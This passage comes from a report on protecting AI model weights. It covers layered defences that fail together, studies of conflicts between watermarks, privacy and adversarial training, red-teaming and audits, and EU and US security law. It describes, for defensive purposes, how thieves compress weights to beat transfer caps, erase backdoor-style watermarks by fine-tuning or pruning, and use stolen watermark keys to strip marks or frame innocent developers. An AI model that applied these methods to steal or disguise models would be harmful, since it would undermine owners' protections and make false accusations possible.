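A blind trial could settle much of the disagreement about whether watermarks survive attack. One team would mark a set of models and register the marks. A second team would receive the marked weights and a fixed budget, disguise the models, and offer them through APIs alongside models that were not stolen. A third team would query all the models without knowing which were which and judge whether each was stolen. The trial should also include false ownership claims from people who had no part in making the models.

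The trial should count correct verdicts on whole models instead of successful queries, and measure how useful each disguised model remains in open-ended writing as well as on benchmarks. It would also need to test about 300 innocent models without a false accusation to show with 95% confidence that the false accusation rate is below about 1%. If the second team could defeat a pooled test of 1,000 questions while keeping 90% of a model's usefulness, owners would have good reason to stop relying on marks they can check only through queries.

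Establishing what a court will accept would take a lawsuit rather than a blind trial. The defendant would have to deny copying, both sides would have to produce their training records, and an independent expert would have to compare the weights under a confidentiality order. Xiong and colleagues object that if courts allowed such inspections freely, companies could make false accusations to get competitors' weights. A court could reduce that risk by giving access only to the expert, and only after the owner had shown a match through the API.

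## Do several protections add up, or do they weaken one another?

Suppose an owner guards a model's weights with three layers of protection, and each layer fails in one attempted theft out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attempts, or one in a thousand. If there is also a 5% chance that the thief controls an administrator's account that opens all three layers, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times as high.

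Adding a fourth layer that the same administrator can open would lower the total only from 5.10% to 5.01%, while halving the chance of a compromised administrator would lower it to 2.6%. An owner in this position gains far more by dividing the administrator's powers than by buying another product.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because some thieves are much better than others. Suppose nine thieves in ten are amateurs who beat each layer 2% of the time, and the tenth is an expert who beats each layer 82% of the time. Each layer fails one time in ten on average. But the expert gets through all three layers 55% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 5.5% instead of the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. A failure rate measured against ordinary attackers is therefore a poor guide to how well the layers will work together against an expert.

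### Shared points of failure

The table lists places where, based on how the systems work, one failure could defeat several protections. Nobody appears to have published how often these failures happen at an AI company, so the 5% above is only an illustration.

| Shared point | Protections that can fail together |
|---|---|
| An administrator who runs the storage, the key server and the logs | Access control, encryption, and the record of who took a copy |
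| The company's login system | Approval by two people, since an intruder could log in as both, and access to the key server |
| A software component that many programs use | Allowlists, monitoring, and the program that handles the decrypted weights |
| The signing keys inside a maker's chips | Hardware isolation, and the check that decides which machines receive the key to the weights |
| The cloud company | Building security, network limits and activity logs |

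Training a model on many machines adds its own shared points of failure. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the machines send their updates to one or a few central servers. This concentrates trust in those servers and makes them attractive targets. The machines can instead combine their updates among themselves, but then they all depend on the system that checks which machines belong to the group.

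### When one defence erases another

Layers can interfere with one another if they change the same weights, even when they have no common administrator. Besides training models to resist theft, owners train them to protect the privacy of people in the training data, resist manipulated inputs and treat groups fairly. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained over 1,000 small image classifiers to test how well three ways of proving ownership work alongside two other defences.

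One of these defences was differentially private training, which limits what anyone can learn about a single training record from the finished model. Let A be the training method, D and D′ two sets of training data that differ in one record, and Q any set of possible models. The method must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ Q] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Q] + δ

Szyller and Asokan set ε to 3 and δ to 0.00001 or less. Adding or removing one record could then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 20, apart from the allowance δ. The training software achieves this by capping how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise to every update.

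The other defence was adversarial training, which guards against attackers who alter an image slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. It replaces the training images with images altered in this way, so the model learns to classify them correctly.

The first ownership method was a watermark made of 100 secret images with random labels, much like Adi's abstract paintings. The second marked the data by faintly changing 10% of the training images, so that a model trained on them would later handle the changed images better than the originals. The table shows the results on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

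| Measurement | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret images recognised, watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| The same, with private training | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Accuracy on manipulated images, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| The same, with the watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Strength of the mark in the data, alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| The same, with private training | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
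| The same, with adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Private training damaged the watermark because the watermark depends on the model memorising 100 unusual images, and private training limits how much any single image can influence the model. The mark in the data survived private training better, probably because thousands of marked images all push the model in the same direction, so none of them needs much influence on its own.

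A watermark can still prove ownership after losing many of its matches. Szyller and Asokan counted a drop of more than 30 percentage points as a conflict, but an owner needs only enough matches to rule out coincidence. With ten categories, an unrelated model that guesses would match about 10 of the 100 random labels, and would match 30 or more only about once in 40 million tests. An owner could therefore still prove that an untouched copy of the digit or clothing model was its own, but would lose the extra matches that would let the watermark survive a thief's fine-tuning.

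On CIFAR-10 the watermark was gone, since a model guessing at random would get at least 12 matches about 30% of the time. But private training had also cut that model's accuracy from 92% to 38%, so few thieves would want it.

Adversarial training erased the mark in the data because that mark consists of faint changes computed in much the same way as an attacker's. Once every training image carries changes of this kind, the marked images no longer stand out. With the secret images, the watermark survived but the model became easier to fool. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the model represents the randomly labelled images as more similar to ordinary ones than they look to a person. If so, an attacker needs only a small change to push an ordinary image towards a wrong label.

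### Which repairs worked

Weakening one defence to keep the other working mostly failed. Under looser privacy settings, the model still recognised fewer than half of the secret images. Gentler adversarial training removed the conflict on the clothing images but gave up protection against stronger manipulation.

Szyller and Asokan got better results when they applied private training only to the ordinary images and trained the secret images normally. Recognition of the watermark returned to 97% for digits and 99% for clothing, and rose to 67% on CIFAR-10. The privacy guarantee no longer covers the whole training process, but that may not matter if the secret images contain nothing private.

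The same separation barely helped adversarial training. Accuracy on manipulated CIFAR-10 images rose from 65% to 69%, still far below 82%, and the mark in the data stayed near zero. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, cite a different repair that has worked elsewhere, in which the watermark uses larger changes to its images than adversarial training covers, so the two can coexist.

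An owner may not know that its protections conflict. Szyller and Asokan describe a company that buys marked data from one supplier, has a second firm train and watermark the model, and asks for adversarial training as well. Each supplier's product works when tested alone.

### Dataset inference and its false accusations

The third ownership method, a natural fingerprint called dataset inference, survived both private and adversarial training. An image that a classifier trained on usually has to change slightly more than a new image before the classifier changes its answer. The owner measures this distance for its private training images and for images the model has never seen, then trains a small program to tell the two groups apart. If the distances measured on a suspect model also mark the owner's private images as training images, the owner concludes that the suspect model derives from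 its own. In every combination, the p-value stayed below 10⁻³⁰.

Szyller and Asokan then tested whether the method would falsely accuse an innocent model. They split the CIFAR-10 training images randomly into two halves and trained the owner's model on one and an independent model on the other. Dataset inference flagged the independent model as stolen with a p-value of 10⁻¹², far below their accusation threshold of 10⁻³.

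Dataset inference seems to have detected the kind of data the independent model learned from, rather than copying. Two companies that buy similar data from the same vendor could therefore wrongly accuse each other of theft. A fingerprint that still works alongside every other defence is of little use if it also matches independently trained models. For this reason, Szyller and Asokan advise against dataset inference wherever an owner cannot be sure that its training data is unique.

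### Predicting conflicts with Def\Con

Testing every combination of defences is expensive. Eleven defences make 55 pairs, and each pair needs several trained models. Duddu and colleagues therefore designed Def\Con, a short series of questions that predicts whether two defences will work together. It rests on two causes of conflict:

- the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes;
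- the later defence overwrites changes that the earlier one made.

Def\Con first checks whether the two defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training). If they do, it predicts a conflict when the second defence changes the whole model or all the data, and no conflict when the second changes only a few records or nothing. If the stages differ, it predicts a conflict only when the first defence relies on a weakness that the second removes.

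A watermark made of secret images is an example of the first cause, because it is a backdoor (a hidden trigger that produces a chosen answer), and attackers plant backdoors too. When Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked clothing classifier on clean data to remove backdoors, recognition of the owner's watermark fell from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the level of guessing. On a face classifier, pruning (deleting the parts of the network that respond to triggers) reduced recognition from 100% to zero. No setting they tried preserved the watermark. Owners who want to clean a model should do so before watermarking it. In one test, a watermark that the owner inserted into the model's answers after pruning mostly survived in copies trained on those answers.

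The researchers compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of compatible pairs classified correctly and the percentage of conflicting pairs classified correctly. A rule that called every pair compatible would score 50%.

| Test | Def\Con | Simple rule |
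|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs from earlier research | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | 86% | 36% |

The eight known pairs are a weak test because Duddu and colleagues refined Def\Con in light of earlier research. The 30 new pairs are better evidence. Def\Con first scored 81% on them, then 86% after the researchers found settings that removed one of the conflicts it had missed. It then classified all 23 compatible pairs correctly, but only five of the seven conflicts.

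Missed conflicts are the more serious mistake, since an owner who trusts the prediction will deploy a defence that no longer works. In one of the two misses, training the face classifier to treat men and women alike changed its decisions so much that dataset inference could no longer establish ownership (p = 0.68).

Still, most of the 30 pairs worked together, as did a handful of combinations of three. All these results come from small image classifiers. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing such interactions, notes that no comprehensive study has yet examined how factors such as model size and the amount of data affect these interactions.

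### Tests on language models

Researchers have since looked for similar conflicts in language models, though not yet for conflicts with watermarks. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models with defences for safety, privacy or fairness. In 77.1% of 166 evaluations, a defence against one risk significantly changed another, usually for the worse. Simple tests could miss the harm, because a model that looks safe when asked directly for private data might still reveal it under a stronger extraction attack.

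A follow-up study, *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applied two defences in sequence, testing 144 ordered combinations on six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. In 57 of them, the second defence achieved its own aim but undid some of the first one's gain, counting even trivial losses. It undid more than a tenth of that gain in 31 cases and more than half in ten.

The effect of combining defences depended on their order and on the model. On a small Llama model, a privacy defence applied after safety training undid 31% of the safety gain, while the reverse order slightly improved privacy. Another pairing of safety training with a privacy defence undid 70% of the safety gain on a small Gemma model, but made a larger Gemma model even safer. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

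They also tested a repair that identified the directions in which the first defence had shifted the model's internal signals, then penalised the second defence for pushing them back. In six conflicts, this removed the loss entirely, and the second defence kept at least about 97% of its benefit.

A language model learns a planted fingerprint during training, so a later safety or privacy update could plausibly weaken it. In a test by Nasery's team, most fingerprints survived further training on other data, but that training was not a defence designed to make a model forget. Companies update their models often, so until someone tests how such defences affect fingerprints, an owner should check its fingerprints after each update, much as it would check the model's refusals.

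### Conflicts between layers of the system

Protections that act on different parts of a system can also obstruct one another. Only one of the conflicts below, a problem with watermark keys, has been measured. The rest are inferred from how the protections work, and there appear to be no published experiments on these combinations.

Encryption can obstruct monitoring, because a trusted execution environment may hide customers' questions from the model's owner too. The owner could run its classifier inside the environment and release only a risk score, but investigators also need to compare accounts and read some conversations. Any information released weakens the confidentiality promised to customers, and any program added to the environment could leak the weights.

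Monitoring creates something new to steal. To find slow extraction campaigns, an owner has to keep records of questions and answers for weeks or months. Distillers want this data, and an intruder who copies the records can get it without any accounts. The owner can limit the damage by deleting old records and keeping summaries instead of full text, but will then have less evidence for a later dispute.

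Altered answers can weaken an output watermark because both change which words the model picks. Suppose two words are equally likely, one on the watermark's green list and one on its red list. If the watermark adds 1 to the green word's score (the logarithm of its relative probability), the model picks that word 73% of the time. If the owner also adds 1 to whichever word would do more harm to a student model, the green word's chance rises to 88% when it is the more harmful one. When the red word is more harmful, the adjustments cancel and the green word's chance returns to 50%. The lists are random, so each case happens about half the time, and the model picks the green word 69% of the time on average. The owner would then need nearly 50% more text to detect the watermark with the same confidence.

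The effect on a student model could be larger or smaller. Xu and colleagues found that answers marked with antidistillation fingerprinting barely reduced a student's mathematics score when the student was the same model as the owner's proxy. Their main experiments did not combine the mark with alterations meant to harm the student. A watermark that changes only the source of randomness, such as TextSeal, should be easier to combine with such alterations, because the owner can alter the probabilities first and then apply the mark.

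Paraphrasing an answer after watermarking it is a worse idea, because the second model chooses its own words and so removes most of a word-level mark. Paraphrasing may not make the owner's model harder to copy, either. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained student models on 10,000 answers from a larger model and tested nine ways of changing the answers, one at a time. A student trained on heavily paraphrased answers solved 69.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 67.8% for one trained on the originals. Jiang regards watermarking as compatible with such defences but did not test the combination. An owner who must paraphrase could watermark the paraphrasing model instead, an approach that *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) suggests may be the best in theory.

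Removing the reasoning was the only change that greatly hindered Jiang's student models. It cut their mathematics score to 31.4% but did not affect programming. It also weakens the watermark evidence, which builds up with the amount of marked text. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of each response, hiding it leaves a student with a tenth as many marked words per question. Owners will usually accept this, since limiting what a distiller gets is better than being able to prove what it took. *Asking Back* (2026) describes a mark that depends less on the exact words. The owner uses hidden instructions to give the model distinctive ways of interacting with users, then looks for the same patterns in a suspect model.

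### Watermark keys as secrets to guard

An output watermark also gives the owner another secret to protect, the watermark key. Someone who steals it can tell which words carry the mark and rewrite them before training a student model. They could also add the mark to other text, so that an innocent developer who trains on that text appears to have copied the owner's model.

The watermark key is harder to isolate than an archived copy of the weights, because every server that generates answers uses it for every word. Like an encryption key, it is also too small for an egress limit to stop. Replacing a stolen key protects only future answers. The owner must keep the old one to test student models trained on earlier text, even though it has lost much of its value as evidence. Separate keys for different groups of customers would limit the damage from one theft but give the owner more keys to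 guard and more tests to run on each suspect model.

*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* reports a measured problem with keys that nobody has stolen. Some keys happen to match the tendencies of a particular innocent model, which can matter even when the statistical test is sound on average. The paper suggests that owners test keys on representative models and keep only "quiet" ones. But an owner who may discard keys after seeing how other models respond could also deliberately keep one that happens to incriminate a competitor. A court or registry would therefore need to see how the owner chose the key, as well as when.

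## How to test a layered defence, and how much protection is enough

Layers can fail together or undo one another, so good test results for each layer do not prove that the whole defence works. An owner also has to test the complete system by attacking it, then decide whether the remaining risk justifies more spending.

### Naming the asset and the attacker

A testable security question specifies what the thief wants, who the thief is, and what counts as success. "Is the model secure?" is too vague. A better question is whether ten skilled criminals with €1 million could copy the full weights within six months before anyone noticed.

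The asset to be protected may be the complete weights, the model's hidden reasoning, or one skill such as programming. A thief who wants only the programming skill may not need the weights.

The description of the attacker should cover money, time, skill and starting access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a usable example. Its outside attacker is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have extensive equipment for cyberattacks but no access to the company. RAND uses almost the same attacker for SL3. The threat from insiders needs a separate test that starts with a real employee's permissions.

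The owner then lists the routes to the asset, starting with every place that holds a copy. Under the code, companies should keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights, which the testers can start from. For each copy, the testers work out who can read it and who can change those permissions. To find routes for extraction, they list every source of the model's answers, including resellers and saved conversations.

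### A measure for each layer

| Layer | What to measure | What the test should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and egress limits | Time to get a full copy out, compared with time to detection | A thief who compresses the weights |
| Encryption and protected hardware | Money and time needed to make an encrypted copy readable | Physical access, if the attacker could plausibly get it |
| Monitoring | Share of distillers caught at a fixed false-positive rate | Distillers who spread their requests over many accounts |
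| Limited or altered answers | How much a student improves per query bought | Further training of the student |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | p-value after tampering | Any tampering that leaves the model useful |

The time needed to copy the weights is not very informative unless the time to detection is also known. Suppose the owner has a 5% chance each day of noticing a transfer. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 9 days to copy, and the thief has a 63% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95⁹). At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes 93 days and the thief's chance falls below 1%. But a thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs only 23 days and has a 31% chance. A test that forbade compression would therefore underestimate the thief's chance of success by a factor of more than 30.

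When testing monitoring, the testers need to hold the false-positive rate constant, because any detector catches more distillers if the owner lets it flag more honest customers. For example, they could set two detectors to flag 0.1% of honest accounts and compare how many distillers each catches. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 honest accounts with no false alarms. The sample should include heavy users and safety researchers, whose requests look most like distillation.

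Testers measure how much a student model gains by training separate copies of the same starting model on protected and unprotected answers. Suppose 10,000 unprotected answers raise a student's score by 20 points, and the same gain takes 50,000 protected answers. The defence then forces a thief to make five times as many queries. Estimates of what the thief must spend should also include the accounts that the owner bans during the extraction.

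The testers should train another copy on answers from a free open-weight model. If that copy gains 18 points and the one trained on the owner's model gains 20, a distiller gets only 2 more points by using the owner's model, so stricter limits would protect very little.

For watermarks and fingerprints, testers should report the p-value, adjusted for the number of suspects, after each kind of tampering. They should also report how well the model still works, because a thief gains nothing by erasing the mark if doing so makes the model useless.

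### Attacking the whole system

The testers who attack the complete system should know how it works. Cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that an enemy knows everything about a system except the key, a rule named after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. The same assumption is sensible here because employees leave and documents leak. The testers should get the network plans, the source code and the rules that trigger alarms, but not the passwords, encryption keys or secret watermark queries.

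For each route, the testers record the cheapest attack that worked, how long it took, and whether the owner's staff noticed. A few failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. If five independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The weaknesses testers find are usually more informative than the final score.

Next, the testers remove one layer at a time and repeat the attack, adapting their plan to the weaker defence. They should do this on a replica that holds a file of random numbers the same size as the weights, so that the real model stays protected.

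Suppose simulated attackers succeed 5% of the time against the full defence, 30% of the time without monitoring, and 5% of the time without two-party approval. Monitoring contributes a lot. Two-party approval may contribute nothing, or another layer may be stopping the same attacks. If a transfer cap and two-party approval can each stop the same attack, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the attacker through. Testers therefore also need to remove layers in pairs. A defence with four layers needs ten removal tests, four for single layers and six for pairs.

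The owner also has to measure how many requests from honest customers each layer blocks, and how much it slows answers, takes up staff time and lowers model quality. Benchmark scores can miss a loss of quality, as they did with the fingerprint that spoiled a model's French stories, so the testers should also rate longer pieces of the model's writing.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a company estimates that stealing its model would cost a thief $50 million by intrusion, $2 million through a partner that holds a copy, and $0.5 million through the API. Suppose for now that all three routes bring the thief about the same benefit.

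The thief will choose the API and pay $0.5 million. Doubling the cost of intrusion to $100 million would not change that, so the extra security would achieve nothing against this thief. Making extraction more expensive helps only until it costs $2 million, when the partner becomes the cheapest route. To make theft cost at least $10 million, the company would have to strengthen both the API and the partner's security.

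The estimates don't need to be precise. If intrusion cost anywhere between $5 million and $500 million, the API and the partner would still be cheaper routes.

The answer changes if the routes yield copies of different quality. Suppose the full weights are worth $200 million to the thief, while a student model trained on the API's outputs is worth $5 million because it has only some of the original's skills.

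| Route | Cost to the thief | Value of the copy | Thief's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | $50 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| Partner | $2 million | $200 million | $198 million |
| API | $0.5 million | $5 million | $4.5 million |

A well-funded thief would now choose to steal the model through the partner, so the company should start there. If it raises the cost of that route to $60 million, intrusion becomes the most profitable choice, and further spending to prevent intrusion starts to help. A thief with only $1 million can still afford only the API. The company therefore needs a separate table for each kind of attacker, particularly since attackers value different things. A competitor may be satisfied with a student model that programs well, while a criminal group may want the full weights so that it can remove the safeguards.

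These tables show where to spend next but not when to stop. A company will normally stop when another layer would cost more than it would save the company. Suppose a layer costs $3 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from 4% to 3%. If a theft would cost the company $200 million, the layer saves the company $2 million a year on average, so the company won't buy it. But if the theft would also cause $400 million of harm to other people, for instance through cyberattacks, the layer prevents an average of $6 million of harm a year in total. The public would want the company to buy it, which is a strong argument for not leaving the decision to the company alone.

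### Red-teaming and audits

Companies can already hire security firms to attack their systems, a service called red-teaming. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 research agenda, they can generally hire teams that imitate organised criminals and some capable state groups, though often at a high price. No commercial team can fully imitate the strongest states. Clients also often give the team too little money, forbid its most effective methods, or fail to make sure that someone fixes the faults it finds. A company can then truthfully say that it passed a red-team test, even though any serious attacker would have broken in.

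The agenda proposes written specifications to prevent this. They would state how many person-years of expert work an exercise needs and which methods the team may use, such as tricking employees, planting malicious software and entering buildings. In exercises that imitate the strongest states, the team would start with an insider's login, inside knowledge of the system and access to the premises. Security staff would not be told about some exercises, to test whether they notice them. The company might have two weeks to fix an urgent fault and four weeks to fix a high-priority one, and the team would then test again.

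An audit is a broader check of whether a company follows its stated security practices. The agenda recommends that auditors test the controls instead of only reading documents, and it suggests barring them from selling advice to the companies they audit. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site, as an example of continuous oversight.

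Existing audit procedures do not cover some AI-specific risks, including distillation. It is also unclear how well AI security audits would work. The agenda calls for research into whether different auditors reach the same conclusions about a company, and whether companies that score well go on to have fewer incidents. Without that evidence, an audit could encourage companies to improve their scores instead of their security.

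Some of the agenda's authors would profit from its advice. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them are co-founders who own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop used to produce the rankings, which placed red-teaming specifications second for cost-effectiveness and audit protocols seventh for importance. The agenda discloses all this, and RAND had the agenda reviewed by people with no financial interest in the companies involved.

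The conflict is a reason to treat the rankings with caution, but some of the advice runs against Irregular's interests. The agenda says that commercial red teams cannot imitate the strongest states and suggests that government teams with access to intelligence could do better.

Outsiders see little of this testing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these describe how the companies plan to manage risks, not how their defences performed. Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections lists many controls, but readers cannot tell from it how long a skilled team would need to reach the weights. OpenAI was more specific about hidden reasoning and published attackers' success rates under older and newer safeguards.

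Companies have good reason to keep the details of a successful test attack secret. They could still publish who carried out the test, the team's budget and starting access, how many attempts it made, and what share of the faults they have since fixed. This would let outsiders judge whether the test was serious without helping a thief much.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can follow the code of practice to meet the Act's requirements or show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

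A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter sets its own "Security Goal", in which it names the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal has to cover at least insiders and the €1 million outside attacker, and take account of what the model can do. The code lists measures for meeting the goal, including encrypted storage, background checks, limits on output rates and, where appropriate, trusted execution environments. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose.

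The code also calls for frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", and for regular outside reviews if the company lacks the expertise to check its own security. The company therefore has considerable say over how demanding the tests are.

The listed security measures mainly protect the model's weights. None specifically targets customers who train rival models on its answers, and none is a watermark for proving ownership. In the invented case, the company could adopt every measure on the list without changing the $0.5 million figure for extraction.

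Companies that follow the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a report that explains how their measures meet the goal. Only national security laws can justify withholding parts of it from the office. The public gets at most a summary, without details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. If someone steals the weights, the company must send the office an initial report within five days of learning of the theft. Regulators should therefore now hear about any theft that a company following the code notices.

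The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

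On August 29 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that some of them covered how providers safeguard their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission did not name the recipients. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so for now the office will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

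### What American law requires

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out, but several states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

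SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and is meant to let the government check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that the law will produce evidence for better ones. But it also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and it treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question. Companies can remove information from the published versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. A reader may therefore learn that a company has egress limits but not how strict they are.

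Critics consider this too weak. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, argued that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. It preferred New York's RAISE bill as it then stood, because that bill required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just describe their practices. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

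Illinois goes further than California on theft. From January 1, 2027, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Annual independent audits will follow from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of the new American rules. The audits will be useful only if the auditors can judge whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker.

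Qualified people who are independent of the companies may be hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie study, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services.

The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. The president's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but does not require developers to secure their weights. It creates a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. The order states that its section on these models does not authorise mandatory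 licensing.

Congress is considering stricter proposals, including independent audits, but has not passed them. Under a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and their models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on its final wording, the bill could replace Illinois's audits with a national system.

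### Attackers beyond any company's means

A company acting alone cannot expect to stop the most capable states, and could lose its models even after spending heavily on security. The strongest attacker in RAND's analysis can spend up to $1 billion on one operation, 20 times the cost of intrusion in the invented case.

*AI Security Priorities* ranks a national deterrence strategy first in importance. Under this strategy, a government would make clear in advance how it would respond if another state stole or sabotaged important AI systems. The agenda also proposes that governments share classified warnings with laboratories, help vet their staff, and pay for security that a company could not justify commercially.

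This is a better argument for government help than for giving up. Even a powerful state has a limited number of expert teams and secret software flaws, and each operation risks exposing them. Defences that force a state to use its best methods make it commit and risk more to steal the model, and they also stop less capable thieves. Their value against a state depends on how badly it wants the model and whether it fears retaliation, which no test of the company's network can measure.

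Government help also has risks. Giving officials early access to a model creates another route to it, so the executive order subjects that access to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. A company that relies on a government for its security will also find it harder to protect its model from that government.

### The cost to research

Security measures take up researchers' time. Suppose approvals and restricted tools slow a company's research by 3%, or about 11 days of progress a year. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, the measures save more time on average than they take only if they lower the annual chance of theft by more than about 6 percentage points. This calculation includes only the company's lead. If a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay.

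A company that keeps its weights secret also loses some of the outsiders who might have found its model's flaws. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that published weights allow more open research and testing. For example, the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

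Controlled access can recover part of this benefit, but it weakens security. The EU code asks companies to give outside evaluators enough access to test a model properly. This can include the model's internal signals, its full reasoning and a version with few safeguards, all of which a thief would want.

The code also says that companies should not store or analyse evaluators' test questions and answers without the evaluators' permission. A company that monitors all its customers for distillation therefore has to make an exception for evaluators, and a distiller who took over an evaluator's account could exploit that exception. To limit that risk, the company could cap the total number of queries and let evaluators run the most sensitive tests only on its own machines.

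### When the weights are public

Access control, encryption and egress limits no longer protect a model once its owner publishes the weights, and copies can spread quickly. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

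The EU code partly reflects this reasoning. It exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing such a model. However, it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that is weaker overall but better at a particular dangerous task.

Open-weight models also affect how long a closed model needs strong protection. If they catch up with it within a year, a stolen copy loses much of its commercial value in that time. The owner could then guard its newest model closely and relax the protection as free alternatives improve, unless the model has dangerous abilities that the alternatives lack.

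The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute says that fear of distillation is one reason the laboratories keep even their older models closed. Under its plan, distillers could learn from the published models without using false accounts, but they would still have a reason to target the newer closed ones.

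*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making openness depend on safety instead of a schedule. It sets out several tiers of access, with wider release only after the developer has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. A model in a restricted tier would still need strong access control, because a leak would turn a limited release into a public one.

After publishing a model's weights, the owner has only licences and marks to protect it. Licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Marks remain useful, and researchers can use similar methods to track how modified versions spread. But anyone who wants to hide a model's origin also has the full weights and unlimited time to work on them. An owner who plans to publish should therefore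 test the marks against people who can inspect and change every weight.
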